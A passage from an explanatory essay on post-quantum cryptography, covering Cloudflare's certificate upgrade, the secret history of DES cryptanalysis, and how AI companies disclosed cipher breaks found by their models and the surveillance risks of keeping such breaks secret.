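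Websites are partway through the same change. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use post-quantum key agreement. The certificates that prove a website's identity still use the older mathematics, but Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue post-quantum ones by the end of March 2027. Fixing the certificates last makes sense because an attacker who breaks them later can't go back and impersonate a website in 2026.

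### Who learns of a break first

Governments used to do most codebreaking, and they sometimes kept discoveries secret for decades. In the 1970s, IBM's designers of DES, an earlier standard cipher, found a powerful technique for attacking ciphers. They strengthened DES against it and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Academics rediscovered it independently and published it around 1990.

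In 2026 AI companies were making the discoveries and deciding who heard about them. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before it told the public, and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its July results. Google disclosed less about its improvement to the quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. Cloudflare notes that Google withheld the method and published only a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Google has the algorithm without revealing how it works. Prince thinks the discoverers of a real break should share it carefully with "critical parties" before anyone publishes it.

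There are good reasons to keep such a method secret. If a company published a way to break elliptic curves that takes little computing power, everyone with an archive of recorded messages could decrypt it the same day. Secrecy gives people time to upgrade and keeps most holders of old recordings from reading them. But it doesn't protect people from those who know the method, and the NSA both defends American systems and intercepts other people's messages.

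A government that kept such a break secret could use it for surveillance with unusually little risk of discovery. Spyware can be detected on each phone it infects, but decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on anyone's phone. The government also wouldn't need a company to redesign its product or hand over keys. Companies could challenge demands under Section 702 and Britain's order to Apple, but here they would receive no demand to challenge. People would keep using apps they believed were private, and judges and legislators would have no reason to ask questions.

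An AI company could also keep a break secret, whether to protect its customers or to sell it. Its staff would then know how to read much of the world's stored traffic, and Sabin and Olson note that foreign spies would have strong reason to steal the method. CIRG wants AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break as well as which they broke, and how hard they tried. Outsiders could then judge what to infer from a company's silence about RSA.

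These secrets may not last as long as the one about DES. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, and several companies and governments can run capable models. If five rivals each had an independent 30% chance of finding the same weakness within a year, there would be about a 17% chance that none of them found it. A year could still be long enough for an agency to decrypt an archive, and the agency would keep the readable text even if someone else later found the weakness.
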